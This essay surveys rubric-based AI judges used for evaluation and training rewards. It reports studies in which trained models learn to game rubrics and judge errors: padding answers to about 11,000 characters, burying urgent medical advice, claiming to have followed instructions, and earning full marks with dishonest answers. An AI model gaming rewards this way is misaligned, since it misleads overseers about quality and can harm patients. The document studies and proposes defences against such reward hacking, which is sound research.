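Criteria written before judging apply to every report, so a second person can use them to check whether the judge treated two similar reports alike. A strong judge's own explanation is a weaker check, even if it is clearer than any rubric, because the judge writes it after seeing the work and can choose whichever considerations support its verdict. Setting criteria beforehand matters more as judges improve, because fewer people will be able to redo the judgment themselves.

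### How a model learns the gaps in a rubric

When a judge supplies rewards for training, the model being trained shifts over many rounds toward whatever raises its score, including things nobody meant to reward.

With a weighted average of yes/no criteria, the expected score is

E[S] = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where pⱼ is the chance that an answer meets criterion j and wⱼ is its weight. An increase in pⱼ earns the same reward whether the criterion is easy or hard. Suppose a rubric for questions about a baby's fever has ten equal criteria. One requires the model to recognize an emergency, and four ask for simple reminders, such as to offer fluids. Raising all four reminders from 50% to 100% adds 0.20 to the score. The same improvement in recognizing emergencies adds 0.05 and is much harder to learn.

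*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this kind of failure in a medical model with 4 billion parameters. Training raised its HealthBench score on criteria written for each question from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

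The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and had the judge score them again. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Changing the aggregation rule so that related criteria counted only if the answer met all of them recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, even though the rubric's wording stayed the same. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost nothing. An AI judge applied the physicians' criteria, so the exact scores depend on that judge, but people chose the criteria.

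#### Better judges and the gaps that remain

A model in training can exploit the judge's errors as well as omissions in the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three frontier models check the judges' verdicts.

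On medical answers from before training, 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts were passes that most of the checkers rejected. During training, the researchers looked only at criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met, and all three checkers rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Training favors answers that the judge wrongly passes, so a judge's error rate on a fixed set of answers can greatly understate its errors in training.

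Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and similarly concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, but errors the model can learn to trigger do more damage, sometimes even if they are rare at first.

Using a stronger judge did not correct the rubric's flaws. When the three checkers used the medical rubrics, they preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubrics they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something and only 8.6% for avoiding a fault. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

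The preferences given without a rubric came from AI models, which have their own biases, so they are weaker evidence of harm than the physicians' criteria. But the two studies found similar results. The stronger judge reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on a seven-point scale in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

Even a judge that applies single criteria well can be a poor source of rewards. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. In a test that cut answers off at 4,000 characters, 97% of answers from the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached the limit, compared with 4% before training. The same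 judge did well for Mahmoud and colleagues, so overall scoring does not reliably prevent padding. A length penalty worked better in a run with GPT-4o-mini, where it reduced the share of answers that reached the limit from 42.9% to 0.2% while the model's score rose slightly.

An overseer also cannot choose a reward just by finding which system best predicts people's preferences. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) compared several systems that write rubrics and judge with them. Using the most accurate of those that compare answers in pairs as the reward produced a model whose answers included claims to have followed the instructions. That model did worse than the untrained one on a test of checkable instructions, such as word limits. When Liu and Wang trained a rubric writer to predict preferences better, its rubrics became less like those of experts.

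Small judges can still be useful in training. With rewards from the 1.7-billion-parameter classifier, a model's rubric score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised the score to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long. These scores can't show whether the model also learned to exploit the rubrics, since doing so would raise them too.

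People's input to a rubric also affects what the model learns. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical questions and tested them on HealthBench. The model trained without a rubric or a reference answer scored 23.9%. Machine-written rubrics raised this to 32.0%, or to 35.9% when the machine had seen reference answers. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%. As with the criteria that Sun and colleagues learned from people's choices, a machine could write the rubrics once it had suitable human material.

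#### Rubrics that reward a false answer

Some gaps come from a mistake in the rubric. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and a small set of documents that could not answer it, and asked them to write a scoring rubric. One question asked for a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents reported no trials of prevention, so an honest answer would say that they gave no basis for a number. One of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that there were no trials. An answer that a second model wrote to suit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

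The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. Across 150 questions, this happened to 8% of the rubrics from Claude Opus 5, the best of 11 models, and to 26% of those from GPT-5.4-mini, the worst. On 45 questions chosen because at least two of three earlier models had failed on them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the researchers' own notes about what the documents supported were never exploited on those 45 questions.

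These rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers. On the same 45 rubrics and answers, changing the model that decided whether an answer was dishonest moved the rate from 33% to 76%. In the main test, Opus 5 also wrote and checked the dishonest answers, so its lead over the other models is uncertain.

Stronger models generally wrote safer rubrics. This is consistent with the mistake being a lack of skill, because the documents contain everything needed to see that the question has no answer. Further gains in capability should keep reducing this kind of error, but they will not reduce errors that occur because the client cares about something that is in neither the documents nor the rubric.

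*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains twice on the same rubric. It also tracks how far the training judge's scores rise above those of a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge, but both judges could miss a requirement that nobody wrote down.

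### When the judge knows more than the rubric's author

A rubric can be wrong because its author is wrong. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, the notes for a question about vitamin D at first accepted the answer that vitamin D does not reduce mortality. The evidence was too weak to support that conclusion, and one statistically significant result pointed the other way. Qin and colleagues found the mistake and corrected the notes. A judge that followed the original notes exactly would have repeated the error in every verdict, though one that knew the subject better than they did might have objected sooner.

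One response is to let the judge overrule the rubric when it has good reasons. Whether this improves the verdicts depends mostly on how often the judge objects when the rubric is right. Suppose a rubric gives the wrong verdict on 20 of 1,000 reports. The judge spots 18 of these, but it also objects to 49 of the 980 correct verdicts. If every objection overturns the rubric's verdict, the number of errors rises from 20 to 51. If the judge makes only 10 mistaken objections, the number falls to 12. Here, letting the judge overrule the rubric reduces errors only if it makes fewer than 18 mistaken objections, or less than 2% of the correct verdicts. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned of a similar problem with clinicians who find too many exceptions.

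The other response is to let the rubric's verdict stand and have the judge record its objection. In the first case above, people would have 67 objections to review instead of 1,000 reports. They would also learn how often the judge is right, which they need to know before letting it overrule the rubric. But reviewers who know less than the judge may accept a persuasive objection that is wrong, or reject a correct one they don't understand. Overseers can partly test for this by including cases whose answers they already know. A faulty rubric also stays in force while people review it, and the harm may be too great if the verdict decides a patient's treatment.

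Recording the judge's objections is the better default where a mistake can be undone, at least until the judge has a record of making good ones. It also separates disagreements about evidence from disagreements about what a report should include. Better evidence can settle an objection that the author has misread the research on vitamin D, but the client can consider an objection that reports ought to include remedies and still decide to leave them out.

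The writing experiment in *Aligning Autoresearch* shows why a strong judge's reasons aren't enough in disagreements about taste. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared sections of good academic papers with versions written by the same two models. When required to reason before choosing, the judges preferred the models' versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. When given rubrics that a model had generated for each paper, they preferred the models' versions every time. These rubrics listed the paper's claims and results, so they rewarded a section that summarized the whole paper and penalized an expert for leaving things out.

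Either the models write better than the experts or the judges have the wrong standard. The researchers assumed the standard was wrong and had a model revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher. On papers held out from this process, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. This is partly circular, because the researchers selected instructions that made the experts win. But under the resulting rubrics, the experts' lead over GPT-5.6 was larger on well-written papers (1.39 points) than on poorly written ones (0.37 points), which suggests that the rubrics measured more than whether a person was the author.

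These expert-based rubrics were of little use to a judge that could not apply them. Qwen3.5-27B could not apply them to stories and encyclopedia articles, although even it favored the experts on paper sections. The expert texts supplied a standard that even strong judges lacked, but a judge needed enough skill to recognize it. Such guidance could become more useful as judges improve, whereas a list of steps becomes less useful.

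### Rules and explained reasons

People can give a judge their standard as a rule or explain the purpose behind it. A rule for the payroll report might be "Fail any report that omits a serious weakness." The explanation might be that engineers fix only the weaknesses a report lists, so an omission leaves the system exposed. Suppose a report omits the disabled logging because the engineers had already fixed it. A judge following the rule would fail the report, but one that understood the purpose could pass it.

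Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, mostly takes the second approach. It favors good values and judgment over strict rules, and it explains the rules it keeps. One reason it gives is Claude's capability. Anthropic compares Claude to senior professionals, whom people trust to use their experience "rather than following rigid checklists," and hopes Claude will understand most situations well enough to construct the rules itself. The document still names a few high-stakes actions that Claude should never take.

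The comparison with professionals is strongest for skill. Senior auditors don't need a list of steps, but they need to know what a new client has decided. Explaining the reasons for those decisions can help because the reasons cover cases the client did not foresee. But explanations leave a judge more room to reason its way to a verdict it is biased toward, and two reviewers may disagree about whether it did. A rule is easier to check and depends less on the judge interpreting it sensibly. Firm rules suit decisions where a wrong pass would do serious harm and the client can describe the forbidden case precisely. Explanations suit the rest, and a rule can come with an explanation so that the judge can tell when to object.

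Little of the evidence compares rules with explanations directly. At MagicSchool, judges raised fewer false alarms after the team let them weigh a count of praise phrases instead of making them fail a response on the count alone, but the team also changed other things. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, a general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the exploitation rate on the 45 hard questions from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, although the drop for Opus could be due to chance. A general principle seems to help, but it helped much less than notes on what each set of documents supported. Those notes contained most of the answer, so the comparison favors them.

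### Predictions

The predictions below are for the strongest public judges at the end of 2027. They are for tests on at least 1,500 unseen items, compared with the unguided baseline unless another baseline is listed in the table. The probabilities are rough estimates.

| Guidance | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed steps, work under ten pages | Accuracy changes by less than 2 points in either direction | 80% |
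| Prescribed steps, records over 500 pages | The steps remove at least 10% of errors | 60% |
| Written standard from a client who departs from common practice | It removes at least 40% of errors, and no less than 10 points below the share for the best judge of 2025 | 75% |
| Thirty graded examples without reasons, from the same client | They remove at least half as many errors as the written standard | 65% |
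| Rubric the judge writes for itself, ordinary work | The average gain across five judges is below 2 points | 75% |
| Reference answer, for questions the judge solves 95% of the time | The gain is below 1 point | 80% |
| Separate call for each criterion | Accuracy is within 2 points of a single call with the whole rubric | 75% |
| Client's own weights for combining criteria | They beat the judge's overall verdict, given the same criteria, by at least 3 points | 60% |
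| All-must-pass checklist with one unnecessary item | The judge fails at least 90% of the good work that lacks the item | 85% |
| Rubric used as a training reward, with 90% of its weight on things to include | Experts who read the answers without the rubric prefer the untrained model on most questions | 55% |

The prediction about a client's written standard matters most to the argument. If judges agreed with unusual clients almost as often without the standard as with it, people would have much less to supply. A fair test would withhold the client's past decisions, because a judge could infer the standard from them.
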